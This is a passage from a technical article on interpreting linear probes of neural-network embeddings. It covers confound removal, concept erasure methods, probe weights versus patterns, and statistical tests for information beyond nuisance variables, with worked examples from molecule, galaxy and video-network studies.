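There are good arguments for treating the part of the signal that is shared with size as real information about mass. Most of the variation in the boxes' mass comes from their size, so a network that correctly computed mass from size and contents would produce an estimate strongly correlated with size. Subtracting the shared part would remove most of that estimate. The same argument applies to Pfeuffer and colleagues' motivating example, predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans. If sex influences brain anatomy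 and anatomy influences misuse, the part of the anatomical effect that varies with sex is still an effect of anatomy.

The argument for removing the signal that mass and size share is that it looks the same whether the embedding encodes mass or only size. Someone may also want to remove shared signal on principle, for instance to prevent a medical prediction from depending on sex, directly or indirectly. Pfeuffer and colleagues say the choice depends on the purpose of the analysis.

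A claim that an embedding encodes mass at all has to rest first on the residual effect. The weight of 0.64 comes entirely from boxes that are heavier or lighter than expected for their size, because only these boxes distinguish mass from size. Crediting B with the shared part assumes that the same weight applies when mass varies with size. This assumption is reasonable if the additive model is right, but the residual variation alone cannot confirm it.

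### String length and molecular weight

Molecules raise the same question about the shared part, because heavier molecules usually have longer text representations. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, trained a network on 794,403 molecules written in SELFIES, a text notation in which every string decodes to a valid molecule. Its encoder turns a string into an embedding of 256 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the string from the embedding. Training used no chemical properties.

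The researchers then froze the network and fitted linear probes for 15 properties calculated from each molecule's structure, including molecular weight. Their nuisance variables were four statistics of the string: its length, its number of branch tokens, its number of ring tokens, and the entropy of its tokens, which measures how varied they are. They regressed each property on these variables using the training molecules, then subtracted the prediction from the property, leaving the embeddings unchanged. They also trained small neural networks as nonlinear probes. The table gives the held-out R² for five properties.

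| Property | Linear, original | Linear, residual | Nonlinear, original | Nonlinear, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.948 | 0.592 | 0.990 | 0.938 |
| Number of non-hydrogen atoms | 0.975 | 0.655 | 0.996 | 0.933 |
| Polar surface area | 0.806 | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.916 |
| Preference for oil over water | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.934 | 0.901 |
| Share of saturated carbon atoms | 0.895 | 0.831 | 0.982 | 0.966 |

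The weight scores of 0.948 and 0.592 are shares of different amounts of variance, as with the jet measures, so the fall does not by itself show that much of the apparent weight signal was string length. Polar surface area is the easiest case to check, because Elabid and colleagues report that the string statistics explain 38% of its variance. The residual probe fails to explain 31.4% of the remaining 62%, which is 19.5% of the original variance. The original probe failed to explain 19.4%. The probe's error is therefore about the same size as before, and the score fell because there was less variance left to explain.

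The same is probably true of molecular weight. Its rank correlation with string length is 0.946, so the string statistics should leave roughly a tenth of its variance unexplained. The residual probe fails to explain 41% of that remainder, or about 4% of the original variance, compared with 5.2% for the original probe.

Small differences between networks also grow when little is left after the removal. In the same study, a simpler network's score for molecular weight fell from 0.917 to 0.311, while the main network's fell from 0.948 to 0.592.

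The figure of 0.592 is uncertain. The residual score was 0.700 with a ridge penalty, and Elabid and colleagues attribute the improvement to the penalty. That explanation is unlikely if they fitted both probes to all of the roughly 635,000 training molecules, because a regression with 256 weights barely overfits on so many. The two probes probably differed in some other way.

The nonlinear score of 0.938 shows that the embedding contains most of the remaining information about weight in some form. A flexible enough probe was almost certain to score well, because the decoder could reproduce about 98% of the strings exactly from their embeddings, which means nearly every embedding determines its molecule and therefore its weight. Some of the score may also come from string length, because the researchers removed only the linear part of the relationship.

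Elabid and colleagues also found that the probe direction for molecular weight was strongly aligned with the one for string length. Across the 15 properties, residualizing reduced the alignment with the string statistics, but it remained higher than for random directions.

This comparison is hard to interpret because the cosine between two probes' weights generally differs from the correlation between their predictions. In the box example with A and B together, the probe for residual mass has weights of −0.36 and 0.54, and the probe for size has weights of 0.7 and 0.2. Their cosine is −0.30, but the predicted residual mass correlates with size at +0.16. Correlating the probe's held-out predictions with string length would be a more direct check.

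Finally, the researchers tested whether moving an embedding along a direction changes the molecules the decoder produces. They moved the embeddings of 50 molecules in 100 steps along a property's direction, decoded the results and recalculated the property. Of the nine properties they tried, the six with the clearest trend rose steadily along their directions. These six included the number of non-hydrogen atoms and polar surface area. Molecular weight was also tested but was not among the six.

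All of these directions came from probes for the original properties, not for the residuals. Even a steady rise in weight would not have shown that the direction encodes weight independently of string length, since the strings could have become longer too.

Whether string length is a confound depends on the claim. A SELFIES string has roughly one token per non-hydrogen atom, plus extra tokens for branches and rings. The number of atoms largely determines both the weight and the string length, so length is a measure of molecular size. Removing length leaves differences such as whether a molecule contains bromine or the lighter chlorine, which few chemists would consider the main part of molecular weight. Similarly, Elabid and colleagues find that the direction for molecular complexity also aligns with the directions for rings and aromatic rings, which they take as a sign that its overlap with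 the string statistics partly reflects real chemistry.

The network received only strings, so it could encode a string's length without encoding anything about atoms. Removing length is the right way to test whether the network learned more than string length, and the residual score supports the claim that it did. Removing length is less suited to testing whether the embedding encodes how heavy molecules are, because it also discards most of the information about weight.

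Researchers can vary a molecule's weight and the length of its text string separately. Replacing a chlorine atom with bromine adds about 44 units of molecular weight but leaves the string the same length. Writing the same molecule from a different starting atom can change the string without changing the weight.

### Erasing size while preserving mass

If ordinary erasure removes too much, an obvious remedy is to tell the eraser what to keep. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed SPLICE (also called SPLINCE) for this purpose. Let s be the vector of covariances between the embedding's coordinates and size, as before, and t the corresponding vector for mass. SPLICE finds the matrix P that changes the embeddings least while satisfying

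Ps = 0 and Pt = t.

The first condition removes all linear information about size, as in LEACE. The second keeps every coordinate's covariance with mass unchanged. Both can hold only if s and t point along different lines, which is impossible for embedding B alone because it has only one coordinate.

With A and B together, s is (1, 0.8) and t is (0.8, 1). The only matrix that meets both conditions turns each embedding into a multiple of t, with the multiplier

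(B − 0.8A) / 0.36.

The size terms in B and 0.8A cancel, as they do with LEACE. SPLICE leaves the covariance with mass unchanged but increases the embedding's total variance from 2.4 to 8.7, whereas LEACE would reduce it to 0.49. The cosine between s and t is 0.976, so by Samanta and colleagues' bound, the amplification must be at least 4.6. SPLICE reaches this minimum exactly here.

A linear probe refitted for the residual mass scores 0.52 after either LEACE or SPLICE. Holsteg and colleagues prove that the two scores must match. Both methods delete only s, as with LEACE and the orthogonal projection earlier, so a linear probe refitted without a penalty makes the same predictions after either. SPLICE therefore cannot recover mass information that LEACE has lost.

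The methods can give different results if the probe has a ridge penalty or if the analyst doesn't refit it. SPLICE makes the mass signal larger, so a penalty suppresses it less. SPLICE's second condition also guarantees that the original mass probe's predictions have exactly the same covariance with mass as before the erasure. Neither result is independent evidence that mass survived.

This guarantee can be misleading even for an embedding that encodes only size. Suppose it has two coordinates, each equal to log size plus its own noise of variance 0.2. In a very large population, s and t point the same way and SPLICE has no solution. In a sample of 10,000 boxes, they differ slightly by chance, so a solution exists. It satisfies both conditions exactly by amplifying a chance pattern in the noise, typically by a factor of several hundred. The erased embeddings then covary with mass in the training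 data as strongly as before, although they contain only noise. Testing on new boxes would reveal this, because a refitted probe should score about 0 on them.

To test for mass, the analyst should fit the eraser on the training boxes, refit the probe without a penalty, and score it on new boxes. With this procedure, SPLICE has no advantage over LEACE. SPLICE is more useful when the analyst wants to put the edited embedding back into a model they cannot retrain and keep that model working.

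### Orthogonal concept vectors

Another remedy changes the directions instead of the embeddings. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied concept activation vectors, which represent concepts such as "necktie" as directions in a network's embedding space. When the researchers fitted a vector for each of 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities, attributes that often occur together had similar vectors. They therefore fitted all the vectors jointly, minimizing

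(error of the individual vectors) + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where each row of C is one concept's vector. The second term is zero when all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and α sets how much this matters.

In two image networks, the vectors became nearly orthogonal, while their average AUROC for recognizing the concepts fell only slightly. AUROC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". Values of α between 0.0001 and 1 worked well for the photographs, but much larger values sharply reduced the AUROC.

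The orthogonal vectors were better for editing. When Erogullari and colleagues used an image generator to add a necktie to a portrait, the ordinary vector also added a moustache and glasses, while the orthogonal one added only the necktie. This evidence consists of example images, but a second experiment measured the benefit. The researchers printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network learned to use the timestamp to recognize blond hair. A white box often appeared alongside the timestamp. Removing the timestamp's ordinary vector from the embeddings made the network much less accurate on photographs without a timestamp. When the researchers removed the orthogonal vector instead, the network performed well on photographs with and without a timestamp.

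Orthogonal vectors are less suitable for testing whether an embedding encodes mass. With A and B together, the ordinary vectors for size and mass are proportional to (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The closest orthogonal pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which assigns A to size and B to mass. This does not cleanly separate size from mass, because the readings along the two vectors still have a correlation of 0.67 and a probe for size still scores 0.53 on B.

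The method can also give different directions to concepts that the embedding does not distinguish. In the embedding with two noisy copies of log size, the vectors for size and mass point the same way. A strong enough orthogonality penalty would separate them, for example by assigning one copy to each concept. The copy assigned to mass would predict log mass with an R² of 0.53, so checking that the mass vector still predicts mass would not reveal that it encodes only size.

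## What a residual direction represents

A probe for residual mass produces a vector that papers often call the network's mass direction. That name could refer to the probe's weights, to the direction in which embeddings change as mass increases, or to a vector that changes the network's output when added to an embedding. These vectors can point in very different directions, even when the probe is accurate.

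### Weights, patterns and steering vectors

Suppose that the lighting varies between photographs of the boxes and has nothing to do with mass. Let m be the log mass and b the log brightness of the light, each with variance 1, and let the embedding be

x = (m + 2b, b).

Mass equals the first coordinate minus twice the second, so the best linear probe has the weights

w = (1, −2)

and predicts mass perfectly. Its larger weight is on a coordinate that contains no information about mass. The probe needs that coordinate to cancel the lighting in the other one.

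If a heavier box replaces a lighter one under the same light, only the first coordinate changes. The embedding therefore moves along (1, 0), which is 63° away from the weights. Haufe and colleagues (2014), writing about brain imaging, call this kind of vector a pattern. They obtain it by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, Σ. In this example, Σ has the rows (5, 2) and (2, 1), so

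Σw = (5 − 4, 2 − 2) = (1, 0).

For a least-squares probe for mass with weights w, Σw is the vector of covariances between each coordinate of the representation and mass. LEACE removes the corresponding vector for size, whereas INLP removes the weight vector of a probe for size.

The pattern describes how embeddings change with mass in the data, and these changes may partly reflect other properties that vary with mass. In an embedding with coordinates A (size plus noise) and B (mass plus noise), the pattern for mass is (0.8, 1). The entry for A is 0.8 only because heavier boxes tend to be larger.

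Which vector changes the output when added to x depends on the rest of the network. If the later layers use only the second coordinate of x, adding the pattern (1, 0) has no effect on the output, while adding the weights (1, −2) changes it only by changing the apparent lighting. An analyst calculates both vectors from the embeddings and masses alone, so finding out which one changes the output requires a steering experiment.

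### How residualizing changes the vectors

The table shows the weights and patterns for A and B together, before and after regressing out size.

| Residualized | Weights on A and B | Pattern in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.20, 0.70) | (0.80, 1.00) |
| Mass only | (−0.36, 0.54) | (0, 0.36) |
| Both mass and embedding | (0, 0.64) | (0, 0.36) |

Once the analyst has residualized the mass, also residualizing the embedding changes the weights but not the pattern. A is unrelated to residual mass, so its negative weight in the second row doesn't mean that A falls as residual mass rises.

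Least-squares weights also add up in a simple way. The weights for mass minus 0.8 times the weights for size are

(0.20, 0.70) − 0.8 × (0.70, 0.20) = (−0.36, 0.54),

which are exactly the weights for the residual mass. The same holds for ridge probes that share a penalty. Residualizing only the mass therefore gives a direction that the analyst could have calculated from the two original probes.

Residualizing does not alter the network, so the same vectors affect the output as before, but it can change which vector an analyst chooses to add. Adding the target-only weights would lower A and raise B, as if the box had become smaller and heavier, whereas adding the residual pattern would raise only B.

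### Angles between galaxy directions

Three related studies compare probe weights for galaxies' stellar mass, redshift (how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, which increases with distance) and specific star-formation rate (a galaxy's rate of star formation divided by its stellar mass). Each study uses the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

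In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to the frozen embeddings of many networks, most of them trained on everyday images. They used 45,000 galaxies photographed by both the James Webb Space Telescope and Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on a ground-based telescope. In every network, the cosine between the probe directions for mass and specific star-formation rate was slightly negative. They concluded that the angles agree across networks and with known astrophysics, which suggests that the networks share a "physics subspace".

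Duraphe, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What AstroPT knows about galaxies*, studied networks trained on 8.7 million galaxy images. Some networks learned to predict the next patch of an image and others to reconstruct hidden patches. The table gives the cosines between ridge-probe weights for networks with 1, 21 and 100 million parameters. "Residual mass" is log mass with the galaxy's luminosity regressed out, and the last column shows how well a probe predicts it.

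| Network | Luminosity and mass | Specific star formation and mass | Redshift and mass | Luminosity and residual mass | R² for residual mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next patch, 1M | 0.951 | −0.590 | 0.462 | 0.123 | 0.101 |
| Next patch, 21M | 0.931 | −0.364 | 0.599 | −0.180 | 0.109 |
| Next patch, 100M | 0.915 | −0.420 | 0.563 | −0.177 | 0.110 |
| Hidden patches, 1M | 0.970 | −0.731 | 0.504 | 0.355 | 0.085 |
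| Hidden patches, 21M | 0.951 | −0.632 | 0.604 | 0.206 | 0.070 |
| Hidden patches, 100M | 0.946 | −0.589 | 0.571 | 0.104 | 0.080 |

Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, combined the embeddings of 22 frozen networks into one embedding of 1,024 numbers. On the Hyper Suprime-Cam images, the cosine between the redshift and mass directions was negative for each of the 22 networks but positive for the combined embedding. Smith and Sourav interpret this as a sign that combining networks organizes galaxy properties in a more physically consistent way.

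All three studies predicted a positive cosine between the mass and redshift directions, mainly because of Malmquist bias. A distant galaxy has to be luminous, and therefore usually massive, to pass a survey's brightness limit. Borrell and colleagues kept only galaxies that stood out from the noise in both telescopes' images. In such a sample, mass would rise with redshift even if galaxies had the same range of masses at every distance. A positive cosine could therefore reflect how astronomers selected the galaxies, which a network trained on everyday images could not have learned.

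### What the angles depend on

A probe's weights depend on the labels as well as the embedding, so correlated labels can produce similar weights. The weights also depend on the coordinates the network happens to use. To see how much this matters for the boxes, let c be log size, m log mass and d the part of mass unrelated to size, with the usual correlation of 0.8 between c and m. The three embeddings below contain the same information, and their probes make identical predictions.

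| Embedding | Weights for size | Weights for mass | Cosine | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c, d) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (c, m) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 |
| (c + m, m) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | −0.71 | 0.80 |

The cosine between the size and mass probes can be positive, zero or negative even though the boxes and the predictions stay the same. After whitening, which makes the embedding vary equally in every direction, the cosine between two least-squares probes equals the correlation between their predictions. These probes predict size and mass exactly, so their cosine after whitening equals the correlation between the size and mass labels.

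This probably explains why the combined embedding reversed the sign. Smith and Sourav whitened each network's embedding, joined the results and kept the main components, which are uncorrelated. Their probes then standardized each component, which amounts to whitening the combined embedding. Its cosines should therefore follow the correlations between the predictions, which usually have the same signs as the correlations between the labels. Whitening the embedding of just one of the 22 networks would test this explanation. If its cosine also became positive, the change of sign would not be evidence that combining networks helps. Separately, the combined embedding predicted mass better than any single network, with an R² of 0.604 on these images compared with 0.560 for the best one.

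The negative cosines are also hard to reconcile with Borrell and colleagues' conclusion that all their networks capture the relation between mass and redshift. The two studies used many of the same networks and images from the same camera. Different scaling of the coordinates could explain the disagreement, in which case the sign of the cosine isn't a stable property of the networks.

Even a poor embedding can produce a strong cosine. If an embedding has only one coordinate, as B does, the weights for any two properties have a cosine of exactly 1 or −1. The networks that Duraphe and colleagues trained to predict hidden patches predict luminosity less well than those trained to predict the next patch. Yet at every size, the hidden-patch networks have stronger cosines between luminosity and mass, and between specific star formation and mass.

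The negative relation between mass and specific star formation comes partly from how the labels are calculated. Specific star formation is the star-formation rate divided by mass, so overestimating a galaxy's mass lowers the calculated value unless the estimated rate rises as well. Borrell and colleagues found that networks' scores for specific star formation on the ground-based images correlated more strongly with their scores for mass on the Webb images (rank correlation of 0.915) than with their scores for specific star formation on the Webb images (0.649). They attribute this to the use of mass in defining specific star formation.

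The best evidence for a shared subspace comes from a different experiment, in which Borrell and colleagues deleted the three probe directions from 21 pairs of networks. This reduced the agreement between the two networks in each pair about which galaxies were similar, whereas deleting random directions did not. The probe directions must therefore contain something that both networks encode. That could be mass and redshift, but it could also be apparent brightness or size.

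### Repeating the comparison on residualized labels

A more informative comparison would use whitened embeddings and first regress redshift out of mass to make the two labels uncorrelated. Any remaining cosine would measure how much the embedding mixes the two properties. In the box example, size and residual mass are uncorrelated. After whitening, the exact embedding (c, d) gives a cosine of 0, A and B together give 0.18, and B alone gives 1, because B cannot distinguish a large box from one that is heavy for its size. A cosine near 0 would mean little if the probes scored badly, so their scores should be reported too.

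The analyst could regress redshift out of both mass and specific star-formation rate, which would remove the linear part of their correlation due to distance. The two directions would probably still have a negative cosine, because specific star-formation rate is star-formation rate divided by mass. It would be better to use the star-formation rate itself. The result would still describe a correlation among galaxies at a given redshift, which the network may or may not have learned.

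Duraphe and colleagues come closest to this test by regressing luminosity out of mass. The weights for residual mass are 69° to 100° from those for luminosity, while the weights for mass itself are only 14° to 24° from them. They argue that if a network used luminosity as a shortcut for mass, the weights for residual mass would still align with those for luminosity, so the networks seem to represent mass at fixed luminosity as a separate factor.

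The wide angle does not support that argument, because it results from subtracting one probe's weights from another's. As with the boxes, the weights for residual mass should equal the weights for mass minus a multiple of the weights for luminosity, so all three vectors should lie in one plane. The published cosines confirm this. In the smallest next-patch network, the weights for mass are 18° from those for luminosity and 65° from those for residual mass. These angles add up to 83°, the angle between the weights for luminosity and residual mass. The sum matches the measured angle to within a degree in all six networks.

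A network that encoded only luminosity would not produce aligned weights either, because the subtraction would leave only sampling noise, which should not systematically align with luminosity. The R² for residual mass is better evidence. It lies between 0.07 and 0.11, with narrow confidence intervals that exclude zero, so the embeddings contain a little information about mass beyond a straight-line relation with luminosity. Some of that information could come from curvature in the relation.

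### Counting directions in a video network

Joseph and colleagues argue that video networks spread some physical quantities over dozens of directions rather than one. They used 392 videos of a rolling ball, with eight headings and seven speeds. For each layer of V-JEPA 2, they repeatedly trained a probe on the 1,024-dimensional embeddings and projected out its weights, as in INLP, until the held-out score approached chance. They took the number of directions removed as the dimension of the representation. For heading, they stopped when R² fell below 0.1 or the average error rose above 80°, where guessing gives about 90°. Each heading probe removes two directions because it predicts both the sine and the cosine of the angle.

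By this measure, speed took up 16 to 31 dimensions, depending on the layer. Heading took up 14 to 136 in the first 20 layers and exactly 400 in each of the last four, which suggests the procedure reached a preset limit there. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network, unlike a physics simulator, doesn't store motion in a few compact variables.

They also tried to change the heading that a separate probe, trained on different videos, predicted from the embeddings. Moving the embeddings along the directions of one to five probes left the predicted heading more than 50° from the target on average. With 20 probes, the average error fell from 83° to 12°.

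### Why the count depends on the coordinates

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that such counts can change when the embedding's information does not. The lighting example shows how. Its embedding is (m + 2b, b), and the first probe's weights are (1, −2). Projecting them out leaves a single coordinate,

(2m + 5b) / √5,

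from which a new probe can still predict mass with an R² of 4/29, or 0.14. Projecting that out as well leaves nothing, so the count is two.

Subtracting twice the second coordinate from the first gives (m, b), which contains the same information because adding twice the lighting back restores the original. The first probe now has weights (1, 0), and projecting out that direction removes mass completely, so the count is one. A network's next layer could undo this change of coordinates, at least if no normalization step intervenes, so two networks with identical outputs could have different counts.

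Jin and colleagues prove the result for a yes-or-no label and any nonzero amount of mixing, with or without a ridge penalty. For a target with two outputs, such as the sine and cosine of a heading, the number of directions removed rises from two to four. In all these cases, mixing does not change the smallest edit that removes the target. In the lighting example, deleting the pattern (1, 0) removes mass in one step from either version of the embedding. The procedure takes an extra round because it deletes the probe's weights instead of the pattern.

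They then ran the video study's procedure on simulated headings, using four-dimensional embeddings. With 4,000 examples and no mixing, it stopped after one probe in all 20 runs. With moderate mixing, it continued for an average of 5.75 probes, although each run was capped at eight. Counting two dimensions per probe would give about 11 dimensions, more than the four in the embedding. One reason is that the projections did not remove a new pair of directions each time.

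Small samples inflate the count too. With 500 examples and no mixing, nine of the 20 runs accepted at least one unnecessary probe. Jin and colleagues ran a separate simulation with 1,024 coordinates, only one of which determined the label. They deleted the estimated difference between the two groups' averages, then trained a new classifier. Its AUROC was still 0.881 when they had estimated the difference from 100 examples, but 0.572, close to chance (0.5), when they had used 8,000. So an imprecise deletion can make a property that occupies one direction seem to occupy many.

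The same dependence on coordinates appears in a real network. Jin and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 embeddings of photographs in which a hand either touches an object or does not. After ten deletions, a classifier still detected contact with an AUROC of 0.599. When they repeated the deletions in coordinates that stretched some directions up to ten times as much as others, then converted the embeddings back, the AUROC was 0.791. Rotating the coordinates without stretching them made no difference. These photographs concern contact rather than motion, so the result does not correct the counts for speed or heading.

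### What remains of the video study

The counts for speed and heading are not reliable estimates of how many dimensions the network uses. There were seven speeds, so the average embeddings for the different speeds differ along at most six directions. By the zero-covariance theorem behind LEACE, deleting those six directions would prevent any linear probe from predicting which speed a video shows, provided the averages were accurate. Deleting a single direction would be enough to prevent a linear probe from predicting speed as a number. The counts of 16 to 31 dimensions must therefore partly reflect the procedure and the sample, which had only about 310 training videos for 1,024 coordinates.

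The published probe counts also vary. At the ninth layer, the main analysis gives 136 dimensions for heading, or 68 probes. For the steering experiment, Joseph and colleagues trained probes on 240 videos at the same layer, and the sequence ended after 25.

Jin and colleagues do not dispute the study's other results. The probe scores still show at which layers heading becomes easy to read, and the ring-shaped arrangement of headings is evidence that the network represents heading in at least two dimensions. The long sequence of successful probes also shows that, in the network's own coordinates, the information remains after many deletions, which may matter to someone trying to remove it.

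The steering result also holds for the network's own coordinates, but it does not show that changing the heading requires dozens of directions. Joseph and colleagues moved embeddings along probe weights, but they could have added the difference between the average embeddings for two headings. An accurate linear probe must give the correct headings for those averages, so adding this one vector should shift the probe's average output from one heading to the other. If this worked as well as using 20 probes, then so many directions were needed only because the embeddings were moved along probe weights instead of the difference between averages.

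A single number such as mass always has one pattern, and deleting it removes all linear information about mass. But an individual object's embedding may not move along that pattern as its mass changes. Suppose half the boxes are foam, with embeddings (m, 0), and half are metal, with embeddings (0, m), where m is mass and averages 0 in each group. A probe with weights (1, 1) predicts mass perfectly, and the overall pattern is (0.5, 0.5). But as the boxes get heavier, the foam embeddings move along (1, 0) and the metal ones along (0, 1), so none move along the overall pattern. Counting probes would miss this, because deleting the first probe's weights leaves nothing for a second to find. Calculating the pattern separately for each material would reveal it.

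## Statistical tests for mass beyond the confounds

A probe's score depends partly on which boxes are in the sample, so an embedding with no information about mass can still score slightly above zero. A statistical test measures how often chance would produce a score as high as the observed one. For mass, the result depends on whether the test's model of chance also removes the link between mass and size.

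### Two null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the claim that there is no relationship to find. Two such claims are easy to confuse here:

- The *unconditional null* is that mass is unrelated to the embedding.
- The *conditional null* is that mass is unrelated to the embedding among boxes with the same values of the nuisance variables.

For embedding A (size plus noise), the unconditional null is false because A has a correlation of 0.73 with log mass. The conditional null is true because A contains no information about which of two equally large boxes is heavier. For embedding B (mass plus noise), both nulls are false. So only a test of the conditional null can distinguish the two embeddings.

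A test returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the null when p is below 0.05, which gives a false positive in 5% of the cases where the null is true.

### Shuffling the masses

The most common test shuffles the masses across boxes, refits the probe and records its score. After many shuffles, the p-value is

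p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The p-value formula adds one to both the numerator and the denominator because the real order is itself one of the possible orders. With 50 shuffles, p therefore cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, however strong the result.

On embedding A, the probe fit to the real masses scores 0.53 and those fit to shuffled masses score about 0, so 999 shuffles give p = 0.001. This correctly rejects the unconditional null, but it doesn't show that A encodes mass, because shuffling the masses also destroys their relationship with size. With enough boxes, a probe on an embedding of size will always score higher on the real masses than on shuffled ones.

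*Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (Lu, Li and Bian, 2026) tests whether the internal vectors of a language model that solves chemistry problems reveal 30 structural features of molecules, such as functional groups. Probes on the vectors reached an average precision of 0.571 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.273 when the labels were shuffled. Probes on two measures of molecular size alone reached 0.342, compared with 0.252 for shuffled labels. Size alone would have passed the shuffling test, so the informative comparison is between 0.571 for the vectors and 0.342 for size.

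### Incremental R² and the bootstrap

Incremental R² is the gain in held-out R² when the embedding joins a model that already has the nuisance variables:

ΔR² = R²(size and embedding) − R²(size).

Size alone explains 0.64 of the variance in log mass. Adding A leaves this at 0.64, while adding B raises it to 0.87, a gain of 0.23. The gain is the R² after regressing size out of both log mass and the added predictor, rescaled to a share of the total variance in log mass.

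To attach an interval to the gain, the analyst can use the bootstrap:

1. Predict every box's mass with both models, using cross-validation so that no model predicts a box it trained on.
2. Draw as many boxes as the sample contains, with replacement, and compute the gain on this draw.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the gains.

Both models must use the same draw each time, so that hard-to-predict boxes affect them equally. For B, the interval would typically run from about 0.14 to 0.33 with 100 boxes, and from 0.20 to 0.26 with 1,000.

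The bootstrap interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of training boxes, because it resamples the predictions of models already fitted. Refitting the models on several splits gives some idea of how much the gain varies with that choice. The interval is also only approximate when the embedding adds nothing, because the two models then make nearly identical predictions. In that case the held-out gain tends to be slightly negative, since the extra weights fit noise.

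### Stellar mass beyond brightness and redshift

In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for JWST Galaxy Images and Low Resolution Spectra*, Cheng, Fouesneau and colleagues (2026) compared embeddings with simple baselines in this way. They trained one network on 1.4 million single-band images from the James Webb Space Telescope and another on about 25,000 short spectra. They then fitted ridge probes for stellar mass to 3,452 matched image-spectrum pairs at redshifts between 1 and 3. The "aligned" embeddings come from a further training step that brought the embeddings of each galaxy's image and spectrum closer together.

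| Input to the probe | R² | R² after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.750 | – |
| Brightness and redshift | 0.807 | – |
| Image embedding | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| Spectrum embedding | 0.764 | 0.856 |
| Both embeddings | 0.896 | 0.902 |

Brightness and redshift alone reach a score of 0.807, and the combined embedding reaches 0.902. The gain of 0.095 is about half of the variance that brightness and redshift leave unexplained.

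Cheng and colleagues did not combine the embedding with brightness and redshift in one model. With enough data, 0.095 is therefore a lower limit on the incremental R², because a model with all three inputs should do at least as well as the embedding alone. For the same reason, the unaligned image embedding might still improve on brightness and redshift if the probe had all three, despite its lower score (0.780).

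The gain doesn't yet reject the conditional null, because the baseline is linear and the embedding may only be capturing nonlinear effects of brightness and redshift. Adding the squares and the product of brightness and redshift to the baseline would test this. Some of the gain is probably real, since a spectrum contains colour, which helps astronomers estimate how much stellar mass produces a given amount of light.

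The published uncertainty, at most 0.011, is the scatter of R² over 40 random splits of the galaxies into halves. The splits reuse the same galaxies, so the scatter is not a confidence interval for a new sample. Still, a difference of 0.095 among 3,452 pairs is too large to attribute to chance.

### Permutations that preserve size

Shuffling can test the conditional null if it leaves the relationship between mass and size intact. Freedman–Lane permutation, named after the statisticians who described it in 1983, shuffles only the residuals:

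1. Regress log mass on size, and keep each box's fitted value and residual.
2. Compute the embedding's incremental R² with the real masses.
3. Shuffle the residuals across boxes and add them to the fitted values. This produces artificial masses that depend on size as before but have no other link to the embedding.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on the artificial masses, including the regression on size.
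5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and compute p as for ordinary shuffling.

For embedding A, the real and artificial gains are all close to 0, so the test rejects only about 5% of the time. For embedding B, the real gain is 0.23 and the artificial gains are close to 0.

The procedure requires a correct regression of mass on size. If the analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship, an embedding of squared size will appear to encode mass, as it did with ordinary residualizing. The residuals must also have the same distribution at every size. If large boxes vary more in mass than small ones, shuffling moves large deviations to small boxes, where they could not have occurred.

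Permutation within strata avoids the regression. The analyst sorts the boxes into groups of similar size and shuffles the masses only within each group. The test is exact when the nuisance variable has a few distinct values, such as foam and metal. A continuous variable such as size still varies within each group. Dividing the boxes into ten equal groups by size leaves about 4% of the variance in log size inside the groups, which is enough to give A a within-group correlation of about 0.11 with mass. That correlation would typically be significant with 1,000 boxes. Narrower groups help, as does shuffling residual masses within the groups instead of raw masses.

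Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on successive periods of a data stream and used a statistical model of their weights to divide the timeline into phases. Guan then tested whether a classifier works better on other periods from its own phase. It would do so anyway if nearby periods resemble each other, so Guan stratified the pairs of periods by the time between them and shuffled the same-phase labels only within each group. Because time is measured in whole periods, all pairs in a group are exactly the same time apart.

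### The generalized covariance measure

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose a test that needs no shuffling. The analyst predicts the embedding from size and the mass from size, using any regression method, and multiplies the two residuals for each box. Writing x for a one-coordinate embedding and f(c) and g(c) for the two predictions, the product for box i is

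Rᵢ = (xᵢ − f(cᵢ)) (mᵢ − g(cᵢ)).

If R̄ is the average product and n the number of boxes, the test statistic is

T = √n · R̄ / √( (1/n) Σ Rᵢ² − R̄² ).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the products. Under the conditional null, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the analyst rejects it at the 5% level when |T| exceeds 1.96.

For embedding A, the two residuals are the noise and 0.6d. These are independent, so their products average 0. For embedding B, the residuals are 0.6d + noise and 0.6d. Their products average 0.36 with a standard deviation of about 0.58, so T is about 6.3 with 100 boxes.

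The test is valid if the regressions estimate the average embedding and the average mass at each size well enough. Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. With 10,000 boxes, the product should be well below 0.0001, so a mean squared error of 0.005 in each regression would be small enough. The condition is fairly mild because the errors distort R̄ only at sizes where both regressions are wrong. If the mass regression is exactly right, a poor regression for the embedding doesn't bias the result.

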